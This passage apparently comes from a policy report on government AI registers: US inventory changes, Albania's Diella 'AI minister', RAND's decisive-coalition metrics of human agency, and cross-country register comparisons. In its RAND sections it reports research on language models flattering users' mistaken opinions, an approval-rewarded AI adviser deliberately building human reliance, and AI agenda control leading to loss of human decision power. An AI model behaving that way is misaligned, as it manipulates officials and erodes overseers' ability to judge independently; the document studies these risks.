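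The descriptions of people's roles changed too. In 2024, Veterans Affairs compared a system called Nediser to a radiology resident, a trainee doctor who drafts reports for a senior doctor to review. In 2025, it wrote only that the system "always requires human in the loop". Both descriptions could fit the same arrangement, but only the 2024 one shows that the AI writes the first draft.

Agencies can also revise their own lists between OMB's annual releases. *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (FedScoop, 2026) compares that department's January and July lists. Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a tool for checking travellers' identity and deleted its description of the safeguards. In January, Immigration and Customs Enforcement listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed. In July, it reported that the tool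 had been running since June 2025, about a year before the public learned of the delegation.

### Copilot in 37 agencies

The 2024 inventory recorded whether each use was one of 19 common tasks for commercial AI. In 2025, OMB moved these tasks to a separate file in which each agency states whether it uses off-the-shelf AI for any of 20 tasks. The 20 tasks include drafting briefings, summarising long reports, sorting incoming email and searching the agency's own information.

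Das and colleagues found that 37 of the 45 agencies in the file named Microsoft Copilot. The share of agencies that reported using commercial AI to summarise long reports rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 86.7 percent in 2025. Some of this increase is probably real adoption, but the new form also made reporting easier because an agency could answer "yes" once for all its offices.

Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees, according to FedScoop. In the separate file, such an agency looks much the same as one where a single office is trying out the same product. The file also has no questions about data or oversight.

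OMB argues that it would be "impracticable" to require a separate entry for each use of commercial AI. This is persuasive, because few people would read thousands of entries about Copilot. The US file also gives some information about commercial products, which Canada's register and the UK's mandate largely leave out. A better compromise would be to ask each agency how many employees use each product, how often, and whether they use it on individual cases.

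Agencies must still report a commercial product separately if a particular use of it is high-impact. As in the UK, they can do this only if managers know about the use. If managers don't know that a caseworker is using Copilot to summarise a claimant's file, the only trace may be the agency's "yes" next to "summarizing".

### Why the government shortened the form

The Trump administration presented the 2025 changes as a way to speed up AI adoption. The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) said the government would stop imposing "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" and abandon the previous administration's "risk-averse approach". The single high-impact category would identify the uses that needed extra care. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing rules for agencies'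 slow progress on AI in a statement published by the White House (2025). OMB's memorandum says that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk and that agencies should be able to understand and carry them out.

Some evidence supports a shorter form. Among entries required to report how the agency obtained the system, the share of blank answers fell from about 20 percent in 2024 to under 3 percent in 2025. Das and colleagues also found that the share of entries naming a type of AI rose from 44.4 percent in 2023, when agencies had to describe it themselves, to 99.3 percent in 2025, when they could choose from a list. OMB also added useful questions, including whether staff who operate high-impact systems have had training.

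These arguments don't explain why OMB removed the question on human involvement. The question applied only to the most serious uses and required one multiple-choice answer, with a line of explanation if needed. The administration's general case for less bureaucracy would justify cutting almost any question, so it isn't a specific reason to cut this one.

### Five times as many entries

The size of the apparent fivefold rise, from 710 entries to 3,611, is uncertain because even the last year's increase depends on which 2024 total is used. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives that increase as 105 percent, based on an early total of 1,757 for 2024. OMB's updated total for 2024 was 2,133, which makes the increase about 70 percent.

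Many entries also describe systems that agencies aren't using. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 systems were deployed or in a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). About 9 percent had been retired but were still included, because agencies must list a discontinued use for one more year.

NASA reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. This increase accounts for more than a quarter of the growth in the government's reported uses that year. A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency had not greatly changed its use of AI, but had started to include research and development projects that it had previously left out.

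GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) offers a better comparison because it follows the same 11 agencies. Their total nearly doubled, from 571 uses in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, while the combined inventory tripled. Following the same agencies excludes growth from more agencies reporting, but not growth from agencies reporting more thoroughly.

The IRS's public inventory listed 10 AI uses in August 2022, and its internal inventory listed 126 in June 2025. GAO attributes changes in the inventory to greater use of AI, late reporting of existing systems, the removal of ended or mislabelled projects, and changes in federal rules. At least 43 uses had begun before August 2022 but did not appear in the internal inventory until 2023 or later. Federal rules required agencies to list every regression model in 2023, but not in 2024.

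The IRS had started work on 84 of the 126 uses since June 2022. Start dates are better evidence of growth than the number of entries, because they show when work began rather than when it was reported. They still overstate the trend somewhat, because a list of active projects omits older ones that have ended. Of the 126 uses, 77 were still in development, so they had not yet taken over any work.

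Among the 1,332 matched uses, by contrast, the number deployed fell slightly, from 584 in 2024 to 579 in 2025, according to Das and colleagues. During the year, 129 uses entered the deployed stage and 134 left it, some only because the agency's new answer was blank or unclear. Matched uses can't include systems that were new in 2025, so federal use of AI may still have grown. But any net growth in deployed systems came from the entries without a match, where it is hardest to tell new systems from newly reported ones.

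The evidence indicates that federal agencies are using AI for more purposes and that general chatbots have spread widely. It can't be used to estimate how many decisions have passed to AI, because a fivefold rise in entries is compatible with almost any change in that number.

The inventory is more useful for finding particular kinds of delegation. FedScoop reports that the Administration for Children and Families, part of the health department, listed two tools that look for grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. Ueland has suggested using AI more widely to keep the government's work consistent with "presidential intent". The two tools are an early, limited version of the presidential control through AI that Rozenshtein warned about.

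### The five questions for the United States

The inventory covers AI in civilian agencies, whether or not it affects an administrative decision. The inventory excludes rule-based systems, so researchers don't have to separate AI from ordinary software, as they must with the Dutch register. But science was the most common subject in 2025, largely because of NASA, so many entries have little to do with decisions about people.

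None of the 36 fields records how many cases a system handles or how many decisions the agency makes. Agencies may have some of these figures, because OMB requires the impact assessment for a high-impact use to compare the AI's expected benefits with existing processes, using metrics or qualitative analysis. The inventory records only whether the agency has completed the assessment.

Readers can more easily find out what the system does, because agencies must describe its outputs and the problem it is meant to solve. Agencies also choose a type of AI from a list that includes generative and agentic AI. These types mostly describe the technology, as does the capability filter on the UK's search page.

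The inventory has much less information about what the human does. For deployed high-impact uses, the form has questions about training, fail-safes and appeals, but none about how often staff reject the AI's output. Das and colleagues found that agencies reported having operator training in place for only 18.1 percent of these uses, and those entries didn't describe what staff had learned about overriding the system. For all other uses, the form has no question about human oversight.

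Readers can compare the three annual files, and the 2025 form includes the date each system became operational or its pilot began, which the UK register's publication dates do not show. But a retired use can disappear from the inventory after a year, and the combined files don't record changes agencies make between annual releases. Das and colleagues recommend permanent public identifiers, a log of changes to the questions, and a stated reason whenever a use enters or leaves the top category. The identifiers would take the least extra work, since agencies already have to assign them.

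## Albania's AI minister and the use of AI in making policy

The registers described so far mostly cover systems that handle individual cases, such as benefit claims or visa applications. Ministers and parliaments make the rules for those cases, and AI can take over some of that work too. The most famous example is Diella, Albania's "AI minister", which has had a ministerial title since September 2025 but has no documented power to make decisions.

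### A minister without powers

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella would oversee all public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, 2025). Corruption in Albanian procurement is a serious problem. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026), a policy paper for the European Movement Albania, cites data showing that 30 former high officials have faced prosecution in corruption cases.

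The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) had already launched Diella in January 2025 as an assistant that helped people find documents on the government's online services portal. In *Albania is Showing the Perils of Outsourcing Democracy to Algorithms*, Jasperse (2025) describes it as an OpenAI chatbot running on Microsoft's cloud.

The decree behind Diella's title gave the software no legal authority. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the president approved a cabinet of 16 members that did not include Diella. The decree instead made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". The constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and the law firm Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* adds that they must be mentally competent adult citizens. Observers therefore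 treat the appointment as symbolic. The opposition Democratic Party still said it would challenge the decree in the Constitutional Court, according to Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*.

The decree therefore gave authority only to a person. If Diella comes to influence who wins contracts, some power could move from procurement officials to the prime minister, who controls the system. That would be closer to the concentration of power that *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes than to people losing control to a machine.

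Jasperse worries about a gap in responsibility, in which officials say they only used a tool and companies say they only provided a service. Naming Rama in the decree closes part of that gap, because voters know whom to blame. But the lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that Albanian law doesn't define how AI may operate in government or who is legally accountable for what it does.

A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real role in decisions. The government had disclosed nothing about Diella's training data, code or human supervision. Battista and Rivas-de-Roca (2025), in *Experimenting with algorithmic governance*, also found it unclear which criteria the system used and how citizens could monitor it. They call the appointment a shift towards formally including AI in political decision-making, which is too strong because the decree included Diella in name only.

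The title did have political effects. When parliament met to debate the new government's programme, Rama showed a video of the avatar in the chamber, and the session ended within minutes amid protests. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that the opposition had debated an avatar instead of the government's programme.

### Diella after a year

In November 2026 Rama gave a speech presenting a new model of centralised procurement. The Albanian government's Media and Information Agency, which published the speech in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, reported that technology would support every stage while decision-making "will remain human". Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic system. So people still award the contracts, and the system that would give Diella a role doesn't exist yet.

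The plan gives Diella a clerical job and a supervisory one. Diella would draw on more than 40 public registries to assemble a virtual file on each business, so that bidders no longer have to collect certificates themselves. It would also supervise the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. Rama said Diella was "being prepared" for this supervisory role. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has set a target of bringing AI into procurement by the autumn of next year, apparently 2027.

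The second job could shift a lot of power even if an official signs every contract. Suppose a ministry wants to buy 50 ambulances and the software drafts a specification with a minimum engine size that only one supplier can meet. The evaluation committee will receive one valid bid and properly approve it. The specification will have determined the winner, but any record of the award would show a human decision. AI is often used at this early stage of procurement. In a 2025 OECD mapping that Brojka cites, 54 percent of the AI models used in procurement supported planning and other work before the tender, and 31 percent supported the tender itself.

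Rama's speech also contained figures that weaken the case for an AI minister. Contracts negotiated directly, without a prior notice, fell from 31 percent of all procedures in 2012 to 2.4 percent last year. In 2025, 23 percent of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3 percent in the EU. Albania achieved this before the new system existed. The figures give a baseline for judging whether AI makes competition better or worse, but they don't show that procurement is clean, since firms can rig a tender with several bidders.

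AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, was under investigation by September 2026 over an alleged bid-rigging scheme, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). AKSHI also oversees algorithmic systems across the Albanian administration, according to the law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Albania*, so it would be supervising its own product. Past tenders would be poor training data even for an honest developer. Brojka warns that a model trained on contracts won through hidden corruption will favour the same bidders and make the result look legitimate.

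Albania's public broadcaster reported in November that a second assistant for procurement, "Gjoni", would soon join Diella (Kokonozi, 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*).

A good register entry would have cleared up much of the confusion in 2025. The British template has a field for how a tool fits into the decision process, and an honest answer would have been that Diella answered questions on a website. Registers can expose exaggerated claims of delegation as well as hidden delegation. They would be less useful for the ambulance specification.

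### Preparing laws, debates and advice

Albania has also used AI on legislation itself. A country that wants to join the EU has to bring its laws into line with the *acquis*, the body of EU law, and Brojka reports that Albania has used AI to translate its legislation and approximate it to EU rules. The output is legal text or a comparison of texts. A translation that has "may" where the original has "must" turns a duty into an option, and only a lawyer who reads both versions closely would catch the error. Brojka does not say who checked the results. Canada's directive would not require an assessment for similar work, because the government's guide excludes drafting.

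The government's plan for parliament goes further, with 83 AI assistants, each for one member, that it expected to be working by the end of 2026. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, the assistants are meant to transcribe sessions, brief members on proceedings they have missed, suggest responses during debates, and help with EU law.

The assistants' transcripts, briefings and suggested responses differ in how easily anyone can check them. A member can compare a transcript with a recording. A briefing on a missed session is harder to check, because the member wasn't there and is reading the briefing to avoid going through the record. A suggested response has no correct version to compare it with. The member is the only obvious person to check these outputs, and usually has little time to do so. The Canadian, British and American duties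 to publish apply to government departments and agencies, so they would not cover similar assistants in those countries' parliaments.

Jasperse notes that Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, has deployed language-model assistants for policy analysis, and classes this with Robodebt as an attempt to replace human judgment with algorithms. But Robodebt raised debts against people, while a policy-analysis assistant produces material for an official to read. Whether it replaces anyone's judgment depends on how the official uses that material, and Jasperse gives no details of the output or the checks. The closest thing to a register of such work is the US file on off-the-shelf AI, where an agency can answer "yes" to using AI to draft briefings or summarise long reports.

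Public consultations show how a summary can affect policy. A government publishes a proposal and invites comments, a language model groups the replies into themes, and an official uses the themes to advise a minister. In a hypothetical case, 20,000 people reply to a proposed housing law, and 40 of them point out the same drafting mistake, which would remove some tenants' protection from eviction. The model reports the ten most common themes, which don't include the mistake. Even if the official then reads 200 replies at random as a check, there is about a 67 percent chance that none of them mentions it.

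People reading the replies in a hurry might also miss a flaw that 40 people had found, and an official could ask the model for rare objections as well as common ones. The record that the UK's mandate requires for such a tool could describe the method and the checks, but readers would have no way of knowing that the minister never heard about the flaw.

### Why registers miss this work

Visa decisions are easy to count because each has an applicant, a date and an outcome, but a policy is not decided at a single moment. Officials gather evidence, write an options paper, brief a minister, negotiate with other departments and instruct lawyers, and parliament then amends the bill. If a model wrote the first draft of a clause and lawyers rewrote half of it, there is no sensible figure for how much of the law the AI decided. Counting words would give a definition that determines who can claim a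 benefit the same weight as routine wording of the same length.

General-purpose assistants are as hard to track in policymaking as in casework. Managers know that their department has a licence for an assistant, but not which uses of it affected a policy.

Governments also have a reason to keep advice private. Ministers need to argue about options before defending a decision in public, and officials may give blunter advice if they don't expect it to be published. In the UK, section 35 of the Freedom of Information Act lets departments withhold information about the formulation of government policy, subject to a public interest test. The UK register follows the same exemptions, so this protection can extend to AI used in preparing policy. The need for private advice is a better reason to withhold a particular briefing than to hide a ministry's use of AI to write briefings.

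EU rules may not fill the gap. DW reports that the AI Act classifies systems like Diella as high-risk. Brojka reads the act more narrowly. On that reading, a procurement system would be high-risk, and have to appear in the EU database, if it carried out one of the uses the act lists, such as evaluating access to essential services. Even then, it might be exempt if it only did preparatory work that a person later reviewed. Software that drafts options for an official could therefore stay out of the database, even though it may have the most influence at the preparatory stage.

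Security and intelligence uses of AI are largely exempt from publication. A minister deciding whether to impose sanctions or send troops may read an intelligence summary that AI helped to select and write, and the public registers would not show it. The lack of register entries for these decisions is therefore not evidence that people make them without help from AI.

### Help for officials or influence over them

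On one view, none of this is delegation. Ministers have always depended on people with their own interests to select and summarise information. A minister can reject a draft, ask for another or call in someone who disagrees. AI could even strengthen the minister's position by making it easy to question a department's advice or to search thousands of documents that no adviser has time to read. Rama's assurance that decisions will remain human relies on this view.

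Niu takes the opposite view, arguing that a minister can keep *auctoritas*, the right to decide, while *potestas*, the practical capacity to govern, moves to whatever prepares the papers. A minister who chooses carefully among three options can't choose a fourth that the software left out. Political scientists call power over the list of options agenda control, and RAND's proposed metrics include a formal treatment of it.

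The software may also reinforce its users' mistaken opinions. Niu cites research showing that language models often agree with an opinion the user has stated, even when it is wrong, and attributes this to training that rewards highly rated answers. Niu compares this to an episode at the court of the Qin dynasty, when the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor, called it a horse, and later had the officials who said it was a deer prosecuted. In both cases, the person in charge stops hearing unwelcome facts. The comparison is loose, though, because the officials knew the truth and were afraid of the chancellor, while a flattering assistant repeats the minister's own opinion with better arguments.

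Both views can be right about different offices. The main question is whether anyone still examines the evidence independently of the software. The logs that Niu proposes would help a department check this, but there is little evidence that AI has already displaced ministers' own judgment.

Brojka recommends that any office using AI in public decision-making keep an up-to-date record of where in the process it uses AI, what the system does, who works with it and how they check its performance. Such a record suits policy work better than a count of decisions, because an office could fill it in for a bill as well as for a tender. It would still not capture cases where an adviser pastes a report into a chatbot, reads the answer and writes the briefing from memory.

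## RAND's measure of who can decide

Counting decisions works for visas, but not for a housing bill that dozens of people have shaped. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), RAND mathematician Alvin Moon and policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux propose looking instead at who can settle a decision. They want to track whether people can still shape collective outcomes as AI takes on more roles in government and the economy, and to find the point at which a gradual loss of that ability might become permanent.

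### Decisive coalitions

RAND's model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a collective decision. The model relies on the idea of a decisive coalition, which *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) traces to the economist Kenneth Arrow.

A coalition is any group of participants. It is decisive for one option over another if, whenever all its members prefer the first option, that option wins regardless of what everyone else wants. The *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) call a coalition simply "decisive" if this holds for every pair of options. Some coalitions are decisive in only one direction. For example, if a committee can change a rule only by unanimous vote, any one member can keep the rule in place but cannot change it alone.

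A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive if any one member left. Suppose a panel of five people decides appeals against refused benefits by majority vote. Four members who agree are decisive, but they aren't a minimal coalition, because three would be enough. The panel's minimal coalitions are the ten possible groups of three.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- **The distribution of decisive coalitions.** The panel has 16 decisive coalitions (ten groups of three, five groups of four and the full panel), and each person belongs to 11 of them. If the chair could decide alone, there would still be 16, but the chair would belong to all of them and each colleague to only eight. The total would be the same even though four people had lost their power.
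- **The size of minimal coalitions.** This is three for the panel and would be one if the chair decided alone.
- **The composition of minimal coalitions.** Their members can be people, AI systems or a mixture.

### Three ways to lose the panel

Moon and Boudreaux also identify three pathways by which AI can reduce human agency, and each would affect the panel differently.

*Human disenfranchisement* means that fewer people have a deciding role. Suppose the benefits office abolishes two of the five seats because software now prepares the files. Any two of the remaining three members can settle an appeal, so the minimal coalitions still consist only of people, but they shrink from three members to two and their number falls from ten to three.

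*AI enfranchisement* means AI systems gain a deciding role. If the office keeps five seats but gives some of them to AI systems, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three members each, but their composition changes.

| Seats held by AI | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI only | Average number of people in each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2.4 |
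| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 1.2 |

With two AI seats, the three people on the panel can still settle any appeal by themselves if they all agree. With three AI seats, the machines can settle an appeal by themselves, and the two remaining people need at least one machine's vote. The average in the last column falls in equal steps, so it doesn't show this threshold.

The table also assumes that the AI systems vote independently. If the two AI seats run the same model and always vote alike, they are better treated as one member with two votes. There are then only four minimal coalitions: the AI with any one of the three people, or all three people together. An office would therefore have to know how similar its systems are before it could calculate the metrics.

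*AI agenda control* means that AI shapes which options reach the people who decide. Suppose people hold all five seats on the panel again. A thousand people appeal each year, but the panel has time for only 200 cases. An AI system chooses those 200, and the other 800 refusals stand.

The panel's voting rule is the same as before, and its minimal coalitions are still the ten groups of three people. But a successful appeal now needs the AI system's selection as well as three votes, so each of the ten minimal coalitions that can overturn a refusal consists of the AI system and three panel members. The AI system can also keep any refusal in place, without anyone's agreement, by leaving the case off the list. The same coalition analysis therefore gives opposite impressions of the AI system's power depending on whether it covers only the panel's vote or the whole appeal process.

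A clerk who used to draw up the list by hand would have had the same power, so the power has passed to the software from the clerk, not from the panel. This is still delegation to AI, but an analysis of the panel alone would not show it.

Software can also change a result without hiding anything, by grouping the options differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes three voters who rank three options in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. One majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. If the voters first choose between A and B and between B and C, then vote on the two winners, A wins. If they first choose between A and C and between B and C, then vote on the two winners, B wins. Whoever groups the options can therefore change the outcome without changing anyone's preferences. This requires majority preferences that run in a circle,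 so it won't arise in every meeting.

In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three pathways and "practically invisible", because people don't know about the options the AI excluded. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) offers another formal measure, which would reflect the shortlist's effect without having to treat the software as a member of a coalition. It defines human power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals. A panel that can't reach 800 of the refusals can attain fewer goals, whatever its voting rule. But calculating this requires a model of how the world responds to people's actions, which is much harder to obtain than a list of panel members.

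### A single coalition for everything

Moon and Boudreaux define a formal end state in which there is only one minimal coalition and it is decisive for all choices. Social choice theorists have long known two arrangements that fit this description, dictatorship and oligarchy. Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. One condition is that there is no dictator, a person whose strict preference always prevails. The usual proof uses the other conditions to show that smaller and smaller coalitions are decisive, down to a single person. Slightly looser conditions lead to an oligarchy, a group that gets whatever its members agree on and in which each member has a veto.

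Neither requires AI. If the benefits panel required unanimity, its only minimal coalition would be all five people, and it would be decisive for every choice the panel makes. A caseworker who decides claims alone is a minimal coalition of one. Many administrative decisions are already made this way, and nobody would say the caseworker's office has lost human agency.

The end state is therefore alarming only if the coalition consists of AI systems, alone or with very few people, and "all choices" covers much more than one office. One system that settled benefits, tax audits and police deployments would meet both conditions. For a single office, the composition metric is the useful one. The number and size of coalitions add little unless several participants share the decision.

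### The data no register collects

To calculate the metrics, a researcher would need to know who and what has a say in a decision, which participants are AI systems, what rule combines their views, and who or what selects the cases and options. No register has fields for all of these.

Canada's impact levels come closest to RAND's measure, because they show whether an AI system may approve an application on its own. The question on human involvement that OMB dropped would have given similar information. A careful entry in the British register could describe a coalition, but only in free text.

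As of March 2026, GAO's table of its own AI uses has columns for the name, description, potential benefits, stage of maturity and techniques, but none for who decides. Although GAO requires a person to review any AI-generated content that informs its audit work, that general rule doesn't show who can decide what in a particular use.

*Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a critique of the US Treasury's inventory by the advocacy group National Taxpayers Union, argues that it is "deeply important" to distinguish AI that assists with tax enforcement from AI that completes an enforcement step by itself. In RAND's terms, this is the difference between an AI system that needs an official's agreement and one that is decisive alone. A register could record this in a yes-or-no field, without RAND's mathematics.

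### Advice that people nearly always follow

Each participant is either in a coalition or outside it, which makes the metrics hard to apply to an adviser. Suppose an AI system recommends an outcome for every appeal and the panel almost always accepts it. Under the formal rules, the system has no vote, so the ten minimal coalitions consist entirely of people. But if the analyst goes by results, the system looks like a dictator because the outcome nearly always matches its recommendation.

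Results can mislead too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, a committee member with no opinions who adopts those of whoever sits nearest. On a committee of three, Zelig and the neighbour always form a majority, so Zelig counts as a dictator under Arrow's definition despite being a follower. Similarly, an AI system's recommendations could match the outcomes because it was trained to imitate the panel's past decisions. The same record could also come from a panel that approved the system's recommendations without thinking.

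An experiment can separate the two by randomising the advice. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 practitioners of causal inference an AI coding agent to help them analyse data and make a policy recommendation. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. Participants went with the agent's choice 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

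More than half of participants rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent at all when asked to justify their choices. Asking officials whether they decide for themselves therefore probably won't show whether they do. The experiment covered choices with no clearly right answer, so following the agent was not a mistake, and caseworkers applying a detailed statute might defer less. But it is strong evidence that an agent can determine much of the outcome even when only people have votes.

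A graded measure suits this situation better. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) treats reliance as the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, from 0 to 1. At 0 the advice has no effect, and at 1 the adviser effectively acts through the person.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the panel's five members independently follows the AI's recommendation without further thought in 90 percent of appeals and decides for themselves in the rest. At least three members, enough to settle the case, will then follow it in about 99 percent of appeals. If each member follows it 70 percent of the time, the figure is about 84 percent. Majority voting makes the panel more dependent on the advice than its individual members are, but all three RAND metrics stay the same because they are calculated from the voting rule.

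In Oberman's model, reliance also grows with use and fades without it:

new reliance = (1 − δ) × old reliance + η × (1 − old reliance)

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly the advice builds it. If δ is 0.1 and η is 0.2, a person's reliance rises from 0 to 0.2 after one round and 0.34 after two, then levels off at about 0.67. Oberman proves that an adviser rewarded for approval will deliberately build reliance if it gives enough weight to the future. In one worked example, the adviser's best strategy includes building reliance in sessions of 16 rounds, but not in sessions of 15. A single check when an office installs the system could miss the change.

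These results are theorems about a simplified adviser, not observations of officials. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan of their own, as a good panel member often would.

### Is the loss irreversible?

Moon and Boudreaux treat the end state as irreversible. This follows partly from the definition, because if one coalition is decisive for every choice, including how to make future decisions, outsiders can't use the rules to take power back without that coalition's agreement. But people can also resist outside the rules. Staff can switch a system off, and citizens can strike or refuse to comply. A model of who wins under a given rule can't show that such resistance would fail.

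In the interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why the loss might be permanent. AI systems in control might not hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. The last two are predictions about institutions, and they need evidence from outside the model.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on research in several fields to argue that extended use of AI degrades the abilities people need to oversee it. That loss would make returning decisions to people slower and more expensive, but an office can train new caseworkers as long as somebody still knows the work. The idea that delegation is irreversible is therefore mostly an assumption, though it is reasonable to guard against the possibility.

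*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates how much influence people have at a given time from the probability that they will lose it permanently. An office that automates every claim for a six-month trial but keeps its caseworkers has little human influence over claims and a good chance of restoring it. Another office may still have a person sign each decision even though nobody there could work out a claimant's entitlement unaided. The second office would score higher on the coalition metrics, although returning to human decisions would be harder there.

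Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess separately whether they could restore human decision-making. The benefits office could test this by turning off its shortlisting software for a month and seeing whether staff can still choose the cases.

### Agency audits

Boudreaux told RAND in June 2026 that the researchers were developing "agency audits". Developers and outside testers already check whether a new AI model could help with a cyberattack or increase biological risks, but Boudreaux says there has been no way to assess how using it affects human agency. Governments, companies and researchers could use the audits to estimate how each new model might affect human decision-making. Boudreaux would track warning signs such as how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles.

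An audit of a model can cover only part of this, because the same model might vote on one panel, shortlist cases for another and correct spelling for a third. Auditors could test in advance how readily people defer to the model by randomly changing its advice, as Herdagdelen and colleagues did. They could also test whether its shortlists leave out options an expert would include. They would have to study a particular office to find out which role the model has there.

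Moon and Boudreaux also suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. Such a rule would stop the benefits office from giving three of the five seats to AI. But if the rule applied only to the vote, a panel of five people would comply even if they saw only the AI's shortlist and accepted nine in ten of its recommendations.

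## How the registers compare across countries

The US inventory has more than twice as many entries as the Dutch register and nearly nine times as many as Canada's. The three governments list different things, so these counts don't show that American officials have handed over more of their work. To find out how comparable such lists are, Das and Guha searched in mid-2026 for a countrywide list of government AI in each UN member state, leaving out lists confined to one city or agency. Their records come from national registers and from international catalogues such as Public Sector Tech Watch, which collects examples of government technology from across Europe.

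### What the forms have in common

Das and Guha reduced the lists' many columns to 23 common fields and noted which of the 16 registers and catalogues had each one.

| Field | Registers and catalogues that have it, by Das and Guha's count |
| --- | --- |
| Name of the system, responsible organisation | All 16 |
| Type of technology | 15 |
| Description, stage of use | 14 |
| Risks | 2 (Netherlands, US) |
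| Legal basis | 2 (France, Netherlands) |
| External evaluation | 2 (France, US) |
| How to appeal | 1 (US) |

The last row is wrong about the UK. The British template has a field for appeals and review, which DWP filled in for its Universal Credit advances model. The row on risks also looks wrong, since the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) describes British records as including risks and the steps taken to reduce them. Das and Guha may have used the brief data on the British search page instead of the full records. That would also explain why they found the British records almost completely filled in.

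With these rows corrected, nearly every government still publishes each system's name and who runs it, but very few publish what a person can do about its output.

None of the 23 fields covers the number of cases a system handles. One covers human involvement, but to create it Das and Guha had to merge questions about whether a person reviews the output, can intervene, or takes part in the final decision. The merged field is reasonable for counting how many governments address human involvement, but it removes the distinction that matters most for measuring delegation. An officer who decides every visa application and a technician who can switch the system off would both count as human involvement.

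### Fields that don't exist and fields left blank

Das and Guha distinguish structural omissions, where the form has no field for a piece of information, from reporting omissions, where the organisation left the field empty. The Dutch register's lack of case numbers is structural, whereas the US Department of Veterans Affairs made a reporting omission when it left blank the answers about the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score. Fixing a structural omission requires a new form, while fixing a reporting omission requires someone to press the department for answers.

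Of the 187 combinations of a register and a field that could be checked, 115 were complete for every record, and 24 were less than half complete. The US inventory has 21 of the 23 fields, but on average agencies filled in only 54.9 percent of them. Argentina's register has five fields and Singapore's has eight, and both are 100 percent complete.

A ranking by completeness would therefore put Argentina far above the United States, even though an American record has about twice as many answers as an Argentine one (54.9 percent of 21 fields is between 11 and 12). A government could also raise its completeness by deleting the questions that its agencies don't answer. OMB came close to doing this when it shortened its form in 2025.

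Governments show little sign of settling on a common form. Das and Guha measured the similarity of each pair of registers by dividing the number of fields they share by the number that at least one of them has. The average was 0.53, so a typical pair shares about half its fields. Pairs of registers that started within two years of each other averaged 0.540, compared with 0.504 for those further apart, but a gap this small could be due to chance. With only 16 registers and catalogues, the test could easily miss a real trend, but it gives no reason to expect the forms to become comparable over time.

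Das and Guha suggest that every register include a small common set of fields, such as an identifier, the responsible organisation, the stage of use and the date of the last update. Governments could then add modules on subjects such as procurement, data, human involvement, risk and appeals. This would make it much easier to match records between countries, but delegation would still not be comparable, because neither the common fields nor the modules Das and Guha name include a count of decisions.

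### Different stages of use

The registers also differ in how many of their systems are running. Where the stage is known, 91 percent of the Dutch systems are operational. The share still in development is 44.6 percent in the US inventory, similar in Canada's register, and 65.5 percent in Colombia's. Part of the reason is that the Dutch standard, according to Peljto and colleagues, lets organisations register a system before they use it but does not require them to.

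The 3,611 American entries outnumber the 1,507 Dutch ones in Das and Guha's data by 2.4 to one. If 91 percent of the Dutch entries are operational, there are about 1,370 of them, compared with 1,818 American systems that were deployed or in a pilot, and the ratio falls to about 1.3 to one. Even the lower ratio doesn't show a difference in the use of AI, because only the Dutch figure includes fixed rules.

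A few agencies can also dominate a national total. Five organisations account for 58.2 percent of the US entries, so NASA's decision to report its research projects changed the national figures. This is much less of a problem for Public Sector Tech Watch, where the five largest of 1,415 contributing organisations supply only 4.2 percent of the records.

### Two lists of the same country

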